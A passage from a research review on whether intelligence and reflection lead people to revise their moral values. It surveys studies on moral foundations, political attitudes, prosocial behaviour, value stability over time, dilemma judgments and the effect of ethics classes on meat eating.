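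If reflective people take both outcomes and norms a little more seriously, the two tendencies will partly cancel in a standard trolley problem, which may be why simple studies get conflicting results. None of this work shows that reflection leads people to a different moral theory. Gawronski and Ng also stress that C, N and I describe patterns in people's answers, not the thinking behind them. The answers are judgments about particular cases, which can change within days while a person's values stay the same.

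### Which values more intelligent people endorse

In *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (2025), Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates asked people directly about their values. They used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on a handful of basic intuitions, or foundations. The questionnaire covers six: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. Care and equality are called "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other four are called "binding" because they hold groups together.

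In the first study, 463 British adults filled in the questionnaire and, about two weeks later, took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In the second, 857 others did both in one session. As Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, Zakharin and Bates compared four predictions: that ability makes no difference, that it strengthens all the foundations, that it strengthens the individualizing ones and weakens the binding ones, or that it weakens them all.

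The results of both studies matched the last prediction. General intelligence had a coefficient of −.24 with the binding foundations and −.19 with the individualizing ones in the first study, and −.25 and −.18 in the second. If these are treated as ordinary correlations, about 42% of the more intelligent half would score above the median on the binding foundations and about 44% on the individualizing ones. A fluke is unlikely because the hypotheses were registered in advance and the second study's results were so close to the first's.

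In the British studies, more intelligent people endorsed care and equality less strongly, as well as loyalty, authority and purity. Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytical thinking dampens moral intuitions in general. If only loyalty, authority and purity had been weaker, one could argue that intelligent people had seen through traditional morality and kept the part worth keeping. Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues found something like this narrower pattern for thinking style in *Bound together for God and country*, where less analytical people endorsed the binding foundations more, but not the individualizing ones.

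Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire. This habit is more common among people with less education and lower test scores, so it would make less able people appear to hold every value more strongly. More intelligent people might also ground their morality in principles that the six foundations don't cover. Zakharin and Bates relied entirely on self-reports, so their results don't show whether the high scorers treated others any worse.

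In the largest study of cognitive ability and Schwartz's values, however, more intelligent participants gave more weight to self-direction (independence of thought and action), benevolence and universalism, and less to security, tradition and conformity. The study, *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024), analyzed data from 15,552 Australian adults who took intelligence tests and a values questionnaire while applying for jobs.

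The Australian data suggest that intelligent people are more caring, while the British data suggest they are less so. Differences in scoring may explain much of the conflict. Schwartz treats values as priorities and recommends subtracting a person's average rating from her rating of each value, so nobody can score low on everything. Someone who rates every value low, but kindness less low than the rest, will get a high score for benevolence by this method. The same person will get a low score for care on a scale of absolute strength, like that of Zakharin and Bates. Both studies could therefore be right, since intelligent people may rank care for others higher among their values than other people do, while feeling less strongly about their values overall.

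The Australian correlations were also weak. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that they came mostly from verbal ability, which depends on what a person has learned. Skill at solving unfamiliar problems was correlated only with valuing security and tradition less. If reasoning ability changed people's values, one would expect it to matter more than vocabulary. The pattern looks more like the influence of education, reading, or growing up in a home with many books. Some participants may also have described the values they thought an employer would like, since they wanted jobs.

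### Political attitudes and prejudice

On social questions such as immigration and women's rights, more intelligent people tend to be more liberal. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2021) cites a meta-analysis by Onraet and colleagues (2015) that pooled 67 studies, 57 of which found that lower ability went with more conservative attitudes. The average correlation was −.20, which means that about 44% of the more intelligent half are more socially conservative than the median person.

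The pattern is different for economic views. Jedinger and Burger pooled 20 samples with 46,426 people and found that more intelligent people were slightly more conservative on matters such as taxes, welfare and regulation (r = .07). The correlation varied by type of sample (.13 in representative samples, about zero in samples of volunteers) and by country (.02 in the United States, .14 elsewhere). They estimate that a new study could find a correlation anywhere from −.16 to .29.

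Jedinger and Burger consider three explanations for the link between intelligence and economic views. Intelligent people may earn more and so have more to lose from redistribution, they may understand markets better, or they may have less need for certainty, which would make them less conservative. In a survey of 3,375 Americans, Jedinger and Burger found signs that higher income moved more intelligent people to the right on economics, while a lower need for certainty moved them to the left. These opposing effects would help explain why the overall correlation is small. Adopting an economic opinion because of one's income is nearly the opposite of revising one's values through reflection, even if one can defend the opinion well.

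Lewis and Bates, in *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism*, studied two British groups of more than 7,100 people each, who had taken intelligence tests at age 10 or 11. Those who scored higher as children were more economically conservative as adults, and their education and social class accounted for part of this. Because they took the tests so young, their economic views are unlikely to have affected their scores. But the study has no record of their economic views as children, so it can't show whether any of them changed their minds.

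*Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) used a survey of 5,914 Americans and found that people with lower and higher cognitive ability were about equally prejudiced overall, but towards different groups. Less able people were colder towards groups that Americans see as liberal, unconventional or having little choice about their membership, while more able people were colder towards groups seen as conservative, conventional and having chosen to belong, such as Christian fundamentalists. Many earlier studies had found more prejudice among less able people, which seemed for a time to be the clearest moral advantage of intelligence. Most of those studies covered a much narrower range of groups, mainly ethnic minorities, gay people and immigrants.

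The survey does not support the idea that intelligence makes people more tolerant in general. Some readers will find the dislikes of more intelligent people easier to defend, because people choose their creed but not their ethnicity. That is a reasonable moral view, and someone might reach it by reflection. But the same pattern of dislikes would also be expected if people at every level of ability simply dislike those who disagree with them.

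### Voting and giving

All the evidence on values so far consists of what people say. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (2025), the Uppsala University economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson studied behavior instead. They linked the intelligence tests that Swedish men took at 18 or 19, when enlisting for military service, to official records from decades later. The records cover 1.2 million people and show who gave to charity, who voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and whose household had a car that ran on electricity, ethanol or another alternative fuel.

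According to news reports in 2026, men were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have such a car for each additional standard deviation of IQ (about 15 points). In a 2023 version of the study, Elinder and Erixson also give the differences in percentage points: 7.1 for giving (from a base of about 17%), 12.8 for voting (from about 43%) and 1.7 for cars (from about 12%). These amount to correlations of roughly .19, .26 and .05. Men with the highest of nine possible scores were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest.

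More intelligent men may have grown up in families that taught them to give and vote. To allow for this, Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers in nearly 6,000 pairs. A difference of one standard deviation in intelligence between brothers went with a gap of 4.7 points in giving and 4.8 in voting. When the twins were treated as unrelated individuals, the gaps were 7.6 and 12.9. So shared background explains a good deal of the original link, particularly for voting. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, estimates that it explains about half and notes that, for cars, the difference between brothers was no longer statistically significant. Income explained almost none of the remaining link, and education explained some of it.

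Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) describes the impact of intelligence as "direct and profound". The twin comparison makes a direct effect more plausible, but it can't rule out other explanations. The researchers did not separate identical from fraternal twins, so many of the brothers differed genetically, and even identical twins can have different friends and teachers.

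These acts may also reflect things other than a person's values. A man may vote because he follows politics closely, which is easier for people who read well. Elinder and Erixson say only that the behaviors contain a prosocial element. Their records leave out looking after a neighbor, volunteering and most small or anonymous gifts. In laboratory games where people share money with strangers, more intelligent players have been more generous in some experiments, less generous in others, and no different in the rest. But among 581 men from the same enlistment records who answered a survey, the more intelligent ones rated themselves somewhat more altruistic (.15).

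The benefits of intelligence may also depend on circumstances. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* studied trust in other people among 24,140 British adults. More intelligent people were more trusting, but the link was only about half as strong among those who had grown up disadvantaged, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit*. Intelligent people who have good reason to be wary may reach a different conclusion about whether to trust others.

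### Why a difference does not show a revision

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 280 of the more intelligent 500 rank universalism high, compared with 220 of the other 500. The figures would be the same if everyone had held their present values since they were teenagers, so we can't conclude from them that some of the more intelligent people started out with narrower concerns and widened them after thinking about them.

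The studies above suggest several ways such a gap could arise without anyone re-examining their values. The twin comparison indicates that family background accounts for much of the link between intelligence and voting. Intelligent people also spend longer in education, where they may pick up the outlook of their teachers and friends, much as less educated people pick up the outlook of those around them. They earn more, which gives them an interest in lower taxes. Zakharin and Bates acknowledge that cause and effect could even run the other way, with weak moral intuitions leading people to intellectual pursuits that give them practice in abstract thinking.

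It would also be a mistake to infer from a lack of correlation that more intelligent people haven't revised their values. Suppose 250 people in each half rank universalism high, and then 100 of the more intelligent reconsider. Fifty of them come to rank it high, and 50 who used to do so stop. A fifth of the intelligent half have now revised a value, but the survey still finds 250 in each half and therefore no correlation between intelligence and universalism. Surveys like these can detect revision only if most people who reflect move in the same direction, which is part of what must be established for the argument about intelligent machines to hold.

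Researchers can tell these cases apart only by measuring the same people's values at least twice, as one long follow-up study in Minnesota did, and checking whether the more intelligent people changed more.

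## Do the values of intelligent people change more over the years?

When researchers measure people's values twice, some of the difference may be change that is normal in everyone, and some may be error in the questionnaire. We therefore first need a baseline for how much scores usually differ.

### How much adults' values normally change

Psychologists long assumed that values settle in early adulthood. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* with two German panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly. One followed 242 supporters of the peace movement, most of them highly educated, from about age 28 to 46. The other ran from 1990 to 2016 and covered 7,833 people from the general population, who were 21 on average at the start. Most took part for only some of those years.

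In both panels, people's scores on a value in one round mostly correlated between .45 and .70 with their scores in the next, usually two to four years later. At a correlation of .60, about 70% of people above the median in one round would be above it again in the next. Average scores changed slowly. Over 18 years, the peace activists' average rating of the importance of caring for others rose from 6.19 to 6.41 on a nine-point scale, and their rating of social order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16. In the general population, most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties, when many people settle into jobs and start families.

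The Dutch results are similar. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analyzed up to 11 years of answers from 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. About half of the variation in scores came from differences between people, and the other half from the same people answering differently at different times. Very little of that change over time was steady movement in one direction. Universalism moved fastest, rising by only about .02 of a standard deviation a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation over the whole period. Benevolence, conformity and self-direction did not change on average.

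Much of the rest is probably noise. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier research in which people filled in a values questionnaire twice. Their scores correlated at .75 after six weeks and at .56 after one to two years. Few people overhaul their values in six weeks, but with a correlation of .75, about 23% of those who score above the median the first time will score below it the second time. A changed score is therefore weak evidence that a particular person's values have changed.

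Neither analysis included intelligence, but the German one compared people with and without higher education. The educated group valued openness to change more in 1990 (3.16 against 3.00 on a four-point scale), and by 2016 both groups had dropped by the same amount, to 2.73 and 2.57. Care for others rose by .15 in each group. The gap in openness was already there at 21, but someone who surveyed these people only in middle age might have attributed it to university. Some of them were presumably already students at 21, though, so university could have had an early effect that the panel didn't capture.

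### The Minnesota twin families

*Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?* (Isen, Ludeke and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to answering the question. The researchers followed 2,769 young people from the Minnesota Twin Family Study, whose intelligence they had tested, and measured their social attitudes at ages 17, 24 and 29. The questionnaire covered topics such as obscenity, religious authority and strict parental discipline. The researchers classed people who rejected strict moral standards and traditional authority as having nontraditional attitudes. According to *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026), they also checked that the questions measured the same set of beliefs at every age, so a falling score is unlikely to mean only that older participants read the questions differently.

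At 17, intelligence was unrelated to these attitudes. Teenagers who would later attend a four-year university were, if anything, slightly more traditional than the rest. Isen and colleagues suggest that conventional teenagers are more willing to do what teachers and parents expect, which helps them get into college.

The groups' values then diverged. People who never went to college became slightly more traditional during their twenties, and the more intelligent among them changed no differently from the others. Those who went to college became less traditional, and the more intelligent they were, the more they changed. The effect was strongest among those who went on to graduate or professional school.

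Among the Minnesota students who went to college, the brighter ones changed more, but bright people who went straight to work changed no more than others who did. If the only explanation were that intelligent people go to college more often and college makes people less traditional, students with the same education would have changed by about the same amount, whatever their intelligence. Petrova describes the same pattern among 3,291 of the parents. Intelligence strongly predicted nontraditional attitudes in those who had attended college, but only weakly in those who had stopped after high school.

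The finding is some evidence against the idea that intelligence by itself makes people rethink their values. Bright people who skip college still read, argue and meet people who disagree with them, and twelve years is a long time for those experiences to have an effect. But the group without college probably contained fewer highly intelligent people, which would make a link harder to detect. Changes in opposite directions would also cancel out, as they do in one-time surveys.

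The lack of a link at 17 is also somewhat doubtful. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness* (2022), an earlier study of 3,330 seventeen-year-olds by Isen's group, found that teenagers with nontraditional attitudes tended to have lower grades, use more alcohol or drugs and seem more defiant to their teachers, all of which go with lower intelligence. A bright teenager who doubts her church's teaching and a struggling one who is angry at every adult may give the same answers, and a mixture of the two would hide a link between intelligence and doubt. Part of the later change could then come from rebellious teenagers calming down. But this can't easily explain the main result, because many of the rebellious teenagers presumably skipped college, and among those who skipped college, no link with intelligence emerged as they got older.

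Research on religion offers some independent support. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations*, which pools studies of whether more intelligent people are less religious, found a weaker link in people below college age than in college students. The link was strongest in the general population, perhaps because college students vary less in ability. This compares different people at different ages, so it can't show whether individuals changed, but it fits the idea that the link develops after school.

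### Why brighter students changed more

Isen and colleagues favor critical inquiry as the explanation. Colleges encourage students to challenge dogma and consider other perspectives, and brighter students are better at this. If this is right, at least some of these students examined the rules they grew up with and found the reasons for them inadequate, which would be close to reflective revision.

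Bright students may instead absorb their professors' views. A student can learn to distrust traditional authority without examining the reasons, just as she once learned to respect it. Petrova reports that the researchers raise a related possibility: calling for social change carries prestige at universities, and intelligent people may be quicker to notice which opinions are admired and to adjust their own, at least on the surface.

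Critical inquiry should weaken whatever views students bring with them, including progressive ones they took from their parents, while absorption should move students towards their teachers' views. The best test would be a college where most of the faculty is conservative. If the brightest students there became more traditional, they would probably be absorbing the faculty's views, and if they became more skeptical of those views, they would probably be inquiring critically. The Minnesota data don't allow this comparison.

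The researchers think professors and courses influenced students more than classmates did. Intelligent people tend to resist peer pressure, so if students were mainly copying their classmates, the brightest should have changed least. Instead, they changed most. This argument seems reasonable, but it doesn't help us tell whether students reasoned their way to new values or absorbed them, since both can happen in a lecture. It also fits poorly with the prestige explanation, in which the brightest students are the most sensitive to what others admire.

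What students study seems to matter too. *College and the “Culture War”*, which interviewed young Americans several times over a number of years, found the most consistent effects on moral attitudes among those who majored in the humanities, arts or social sciences. This fits both explanations, because such courses often teach students to criticize social norms and also tend to have liberal teachers. The results for students with conservative parents are more revealing, because majoring in these subjects had no significant effect on their moral progressivism or concern for social order. If good arguments were the main cause of the changes, one might expect these students to change the most, since they had the most to reconsider. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a real effect, but perhaps people accept new moral ideas most readily when the ideas suit what they already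 think.

Even a student who changes her mind by thinking may keep the same values. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* proposes a model in which people are swayed by different kinds of moral argument. The more liberal they are, the more exclusively they rely on arguments about harm and fairness. They have to understand such an argument to respond to it, so the model predicts that cognitive ability will affect moral opinions most among liberals. A student convinced by one of these arguments has changed her opinion, but she may care about harm as much as she did before.

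It's also possible that college had little effect and that the values of people who went and people who didn't would have diverged anyway. Future students were slightly more traditional at 17, so college didn't just attract young people who were already progressive. But they may have differed in other ways, such as curiosity, that affected their attitudes only later. The brightest students may have gone to more demanding colleges with a more progressive culture. People who skip college also tend to marry and have children earlier, which could make them more conventional.

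A similar divergence has occurred in Britain, as well as in Minnesota. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* used data from 1994 to 2020 and found that graduates' attitudes changed between youth and adulthood, often by more than those of non-graduates or in the opposite direction. This makes it plausible that university changes people, but does not show whether they reflect on their values while they are there.

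So far, absorption explains the Minnesota results at least as well as critical inquiry does. Brighter students would learn more of what colleges teach under either explanation, and nobody asked them how they came to their new views.

### Gifted children twenty years later

In *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow (1996) gave 203 people in the top 1% of ability a questionnaire called the Study of Values at age 13 and again 20 years later. It measures how much people care about six themes: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was .37.

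At that correlation, about 62 of every 100 gifted children who scored above the median on a theme at 13 would still be above it at 33.

Some of this movement is measurement error, which makes very intelligent people's values look less stable than they are. If the Study of Values is about as repeatable as the questionnaires that gave a correlation of .75 after six weeks, we can roughly correct for this by dividing .37 by .75. The corrected correlation is .49, which raises the share who stay above the median from 62% to about 66%.

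Most of the remaining change could be due to growing up. Between 13 and 33, people go through puberty, leave home, find work and often have children. Such events may also cause much of the later change. *Work preferences, life values, and personal views of top math/science graduate students* compared the work preferences of 530 highly able people at 25 and 35. Their priorities shifted over those ten years. Some differences between men and women widened, and these differences were larger among parents than among people without children. Becoming a parent can change what someone wants from a job without them reconsidering whether their old ambitions were good.

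The biggest problem is that Lubinski and colleagues had no comparison group of average ability. If ordinary children's scores also correlate at .37 over 20 years, intelligence makes no difference to how much values change. If their correlation is .20, gifted people's values are unusually stable, and if it is .60, gifted people's values are unusually changeable.

*Exploring exceptional minds* (Krolo, Sparfeldt and Rost, 2026) compared the political views of gifted adults with those of adults of average intelligence. The researchers gave intelligence tests to 7,023 German third-graders, picked out children with an IQ of at least 130, and matched them with children of average intelligence from similar families and schools. They tested both groups again in ninth grade. At about 43, 87 of the gifted group and 71 of the average group answered questions about politics. On a scale from 1 (left) to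 10 (right), the gifted adults averaged 4.40 and the others 4.84. The answers were about equally spread out in both groups, so the gifted adults were no more scattered towards the extremes.

With so few people, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The study had only about a 37% probability of detecting a true difference of .3 of a standard deviation, and a Bayesian analysis favored no difference over some difference by a factor of just 1.5, which is hardly evidence. A clearer result was that gifted men were less conservative than men of average intelligence (2.45 against 2.93 on a five-point scale), while the women in the two groups did not differ significantly. But Krolo and colleagues measured political views only in middle age, so they had no earlier attitudes to compare them with. Lubinski and colleagues had earlier values but no comparison group.

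### British children born in 1970

Two studies used the same group of British people, born in one week of April 1970, who took intelligence tests at 10 and answered questions about their lives at 30. One is unusual in this literature because it concerns behaviour. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) found that 366 of 8,170 participants (4.5%) called themselves vegetarian at 30. Each additional 15 points of childhood IQ multiplied the odds of being vegetarian by 1.38, or by 1.20 after adjusting for sex, social class and qualifications.

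These effects are modest. If 4.5% of people with an IQ of 100 are vegetarian, an odds ratio of 1.38 implies that about 6.1% of people with an IQ of 115 are, and a ratio of 1.20 implies about 5.4%. The adjusted figure may underestimate the effect of intelligence, because some of that effect comes through education, as when a bright child goes to university, meets the arguments against eating meat and gives it up. Adjusting for qualifications removes that part of the effect.

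Of the vegetarians at 30 who had also answered questions at 16, only 32% were already vegetarian at 16. The rest gave up meat as adults or near-adults, years after taking the intelligence test, so their diet can't have raised their scores. This is a promising sign that they rethought their values, since people have long given up meat mainly for ethical reasons.

Gale and colleagues had no information on participants' reasons for being vegetarian. They were studying whether diet helps explain why intelligent children have less heart disease later in life. They suggest that vegetarianism may be one of many lifestyle preferences that vary with intelligence, like choice of newspaper. Vegetarians were more likely to work in education (17% against 9%) and to favor redistributing income (50% against 41%). These differences may reflect ethical commitments, but could equally reflect their social circles.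 A third of the vegetarians ate fish or chicken. Someone who gives up meat out of concern for animals may have had that concern since childhood and only later learned how farms treat animals. Classroom experiments on the ethics of eating meat are a better test of whether arguments change what people eat.

The other study, *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary and colleagues, 2008), combined the views of 7,070 members of the group on race, working women, social issues and democracy into one measure of how liberal and antitraditional they were. Krolo and colleagues report that childhood intelligence predicted this measure with a standardized coefficient of about .46 for men and .45 for women. Treated as a correlation, .45 means that about 65% of the more intelligent half would be above the median in liberal attitudes. The link is much stronger than the average of .20 that Onraet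 and colleagues found across studies, probably in part because the study's statistical method removes measurement error. Educational qualifications accounted for some of the link and occupational class for none of it.

This study has the same gap as Lewis and Bates's work on economic views, because nobody measured the children's attitudes at 10. Those who became liberal adults may have revised the values of a traditional home, or they may have grown up with liberal parents and kept their views.

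### The four tests

None of these studies asked people whether they had examined a value and judged it inadequate, so none passes the evaluation test. The studies differ more on the other tests.

| Study | Did values change? | What caused it? | Did it last and affect conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and Dutch panels (Smallenbroek and colleagues; Smallenbroek and Stanciu) | Yes, slowly | Unknown; age and life events are likely | Followed for up to 26 years, but no record of conduct |
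| Minnesota families (Isen and colleagues) | Attitudes to moral rules and authority did | College is plausible; reflection is one possible reason | Followed for 12 years, but no record of conduct |
| Gifted children (Lubinski and colleagues) | Yes, mixed with measurement error | Unknown; growing up is likely | Unknown, with only two measurements |
| Vegetarianism (Gale and colleagues) | Diet did; values unknown | Unknown | Reported conduct, but not how long it lasted |
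| Liberal attitudes (Deary and colleagues) | Unknown, with one measurement | Unknown | Unknown |

Asking people in each round why their views had changed would have helped only somewhat, because they may have come up with their reasons afterward. Experiments that prompt people to think about a moral question give a more direct answer.

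## Does thinking about a moral question change what people judge and do?

Some people who change their answer to a moral question after thinking about it would have changed it anyway. Experiments on reflection therefore need a baseline, as the long follow-up studies did. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) provides one for moral judgments.

### How often judgments change without an argument

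Researchers asked 288 people, almost all of them British, about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) gives the wording of the dilemmas. In one, a man on a pier sees a shark heading for five swimmers and could make a noise that would draw it to a lone swimmer instead. In another, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated each act from 1 (the person definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 as neutral. About a week later they rated the same six acts again, after the researchers had changed the characters' names to make people less likely to remember the stories.

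Within a week, almost half of the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, switching between "should" and "should not". These reversals were least common for the surgeon dilemma (8%) and most common for one about poison gas (20%). Few were small, and the average was 3.6 points. More than half of participants (54%) reversed at least one judgment.

These changes might be a sign of reflection if people had reconsidered the dilemmas during the week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for evidence of this in three ways among 241 participants who returned for a third round.

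When asked directly, about 16% of people said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. They made 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, so they reversed their judgments only slightly more often than everyone else. People often misremember why they changed their minds, but such errors seem unlikely to hide a large effect of reflection.

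Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also expected changes made for good reasons to last. Instead, people who had changed a rating once were more likely than others to change it again by the third round, and they conclude that the changes did not generally persist. This seems right if changes of any size are counted, since a rough calculation from their figures suggests that more than half of the ratings that moved once moved again. It is less clear for reversals, in which a rating crossed the midpoint of the scale. A first reversal multiplied the odds of a second by 4.9, but only 12% of all judgments reversed between the second and third rounds, so probably only about a third of the people who reversed once did so again. Many reversals may therefore have lasted a week or more, though that is a very short time for a change of view reached by reflection.

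If reflection caused the changes, reflective people should have changed their judgments more often. Scores for actively open-minded thinking, need for cognition and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) did not predict whether a rating changed. Open-mindedness didn't predict reversals either, and the other two measures predicted them only weakly and in opposite directions. If a typical person reverses 14% of her judgments, someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition would reverse about 16%, and someone one standard deviation higher on the CRT about 12%. The need for cognition scale was also short and unreliable.

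Rehren's earlier thesis found that people's answers to ordinary moral statements from two questionnaires were about as unstable as their answers to sacrificial dilemmas, which suggests that the instability isn't just due to the dilemmas being unusually hard to decide. Mood, tiredness and inattention may explain much of the change. If one in seven people switch sides after a week of moral reflection, that is no more than would be likely without it.

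### Time to think, and something to think about

Many experimenters have tried to control how much people think by telling them to deliberate, making them wait before answering, or hindering thought with a time limit or a memory task. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. More thought moved answers towards the consequentialist option by only .06 of a standard deviation, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With a difference that small, a person who was free to think would have about a 52% chance of giving more consequentialist answers than a person who was not. There were signs that small studies with contrary results had gone unpublished, and one method of correcting for this reduced the estimate to −.02.

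*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports one of the larger experiments, with about 1,100 people. Those who had to answer quickly chose the utilitarian option in 48.6% of dilemmas, and those who had to wait chose it in 45.3%.

These averages show that extra thought doesn't push people in one particular direction. It may still change individual judgments, with some people moving towards sacrificing the one and others moving away from it. The results in Rehren's analysis varied a good deal. But extra time may also do little if people have nothing new to think about, so other experimenters have given them arguments.

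In the best-known experiment of this kind, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) told participants about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex. Most people condemn this but find it hard to say why. Participants then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, and so has no bearing on a couple who use contraception. The weak one was that the act added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants had to answer at once, while others had two minutes to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only if they had time to think, which suggested that reasoning can overcome a powerful intuition.

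The result has not replicated. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two much larger replications with Czech students. Among 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. Among 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no greater for those who had time to think. The effect may still exist in some groups or settings, but the original result is no longer good evidence that reflection makes people responsive to moral arguments. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, records two more failures to reproduce findings from the original paper. At least one concerned that paper's other experiment, in which taking the CRT beforehand seemed to make people's moral judgments more utilitarian.

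Thinking about one's own reasons has had a more consistent effect. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments with a total of 917 people. The researchers told some participants to go with their gut reaction to each dilemma and others to think about reasons that would justify their answer. They analyzed the answers with the CNI model, which separates sensitivity to consequences from sensitivity to moral norms. The table shows the estimates of sensitivity to norms, which can range from 0 to 1.

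| Experiment | Participants | Gut reaction | Thinking about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, United States | 165 | .40 | .49 |
| Laboratory, students | 249 | .56 | .62 |
| Online, Britain | 503 | .61 | .67 |

In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons gave more weight to norms such as the one against killing, but they became more sensitive to consequences in only one. In the third experiment, the researchers asked another group to pause and think about their intuitions. This group scored .59, about the same as people who went with their gut. So thinking about reasons seems to matter more than just stopping to think.

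The reasons group may also have answered differently because Ng and colleagues told them, and nobody else, that they would have to explain their answers at the end. Some participants may have chosen "killing is wrong" because it is easy to defend to a stranger. The experiments also compared different people, so they show how thinking about reasons affects a judgment as someone forms it, but not whether it would lead someone to give up a judgment they already held. Ng and colleagues cite a series of studies by Stanley and colleagues in which people first decided a dilemma and then weighed reasons for and against their decision. The participants rarely changed their decisions, whichever side the reasons favored. Most adults already have values when they reflect on them, so they are more like the people in Stanley's studies.

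### A conflict between a principle and a case

Philosophers often test a principle by looking for a case where following it seems wrong. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tried this on ordinary people. Most people agree strongly that in matters of life and death one should take "whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most also think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Horne and colleagues had some participants judge the surgeon's case among several unrelated stories, while a control group read a different set. Both groups then rated the principle, along with other statements included to disguise the study's purpose.

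People who had just considered the surgeon case agreed with the principle less, by about .8 of a standard deviation. Six hours later the gap was still about .6. In a second experiment, some participants did not see the principle until the six hours had passed, and those who had read about the surgeon still agreed with it less. This makes it less likely that they only wanted their answers to look consistent. Nobody had argued with them, so they had apparently noticed the conflict themselves.

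Among experiments with moral dilemmas, this study comes fairly close to showing reflective revision. Participants gave a general principle less support after comparing it with a case, and the control group makes it likely that the case caused the change. But only about a third came back after six hours (67 of 195 in the first experiment). Their earlier ratings were similar to those of the people who dropped out, but six hours is a very short follow-up.

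It is also unclear how much the participants changed. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have been thinking of killing when they agreed to "whatever means necessary". If so, the surgeon's case would have shown them what the words implied, and they could still have cared just as much about saving lives.

The participants kept their intuition about the surgeon and lowered their support for the principle. A committed utilitarian facing the same conflict might keep the principle and conclude that the intuition was a prejudice. Either change would make a person's views more consistent. So even if intelligent people are better at finding conflicts among their values, we can't predict from this which values they will keep.

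### Teaching students about meat

All of these experiments measured what people say about imaginary cases. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, studied actual behavior. The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control group, the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

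In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell by about a seventh, to 45%, among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the control group.

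This is some of the best evidence that moral teaching can change conduct. Restaurant tills recorded the purchases, so the result doesn't depend on what students said they bought, and the control group makes it hard to attribute the drop to the season or a new menu. But the receipts don't cover what students ate at home or off campus. The researchers also gave students food vouchers as a second measure of their choices, but few used them and the researchers found no effect on that measure.

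The reason the students' behavior changed is less clear. They might have found the argument convincing, been upset by the video, or picked up the opinions of the teaching assistant and their classmates. In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same researchers tested whether the video mattered. All 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, but only half saw footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who saw the footage and those who didn't. So reading and discussion seem to be enough to change opinions. But because every student studied vegetarianism, this study can't show how many would have changed their minds without the class.

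This kind of change meets more of the tests for reflective revision than anything in the long follow-up studies, because students examined a moral question and the class caused some of them to act differently. But Rachels' argument relies on a value most readers already hold, that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good reason. A student who accepts the argument may have applied that value to what she eats rather than acquired a new one. The researchers also didn't compare students by intelligence, so we don't know whether more intelligent students were more likely to act on the argument.

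### The conduct of ethics professors

An hour of discussion can change what students eat, but a career in ethics may not make people behave better. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields in the United States. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, keeping in touch with one's mother, and replying to students' emails. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of them.

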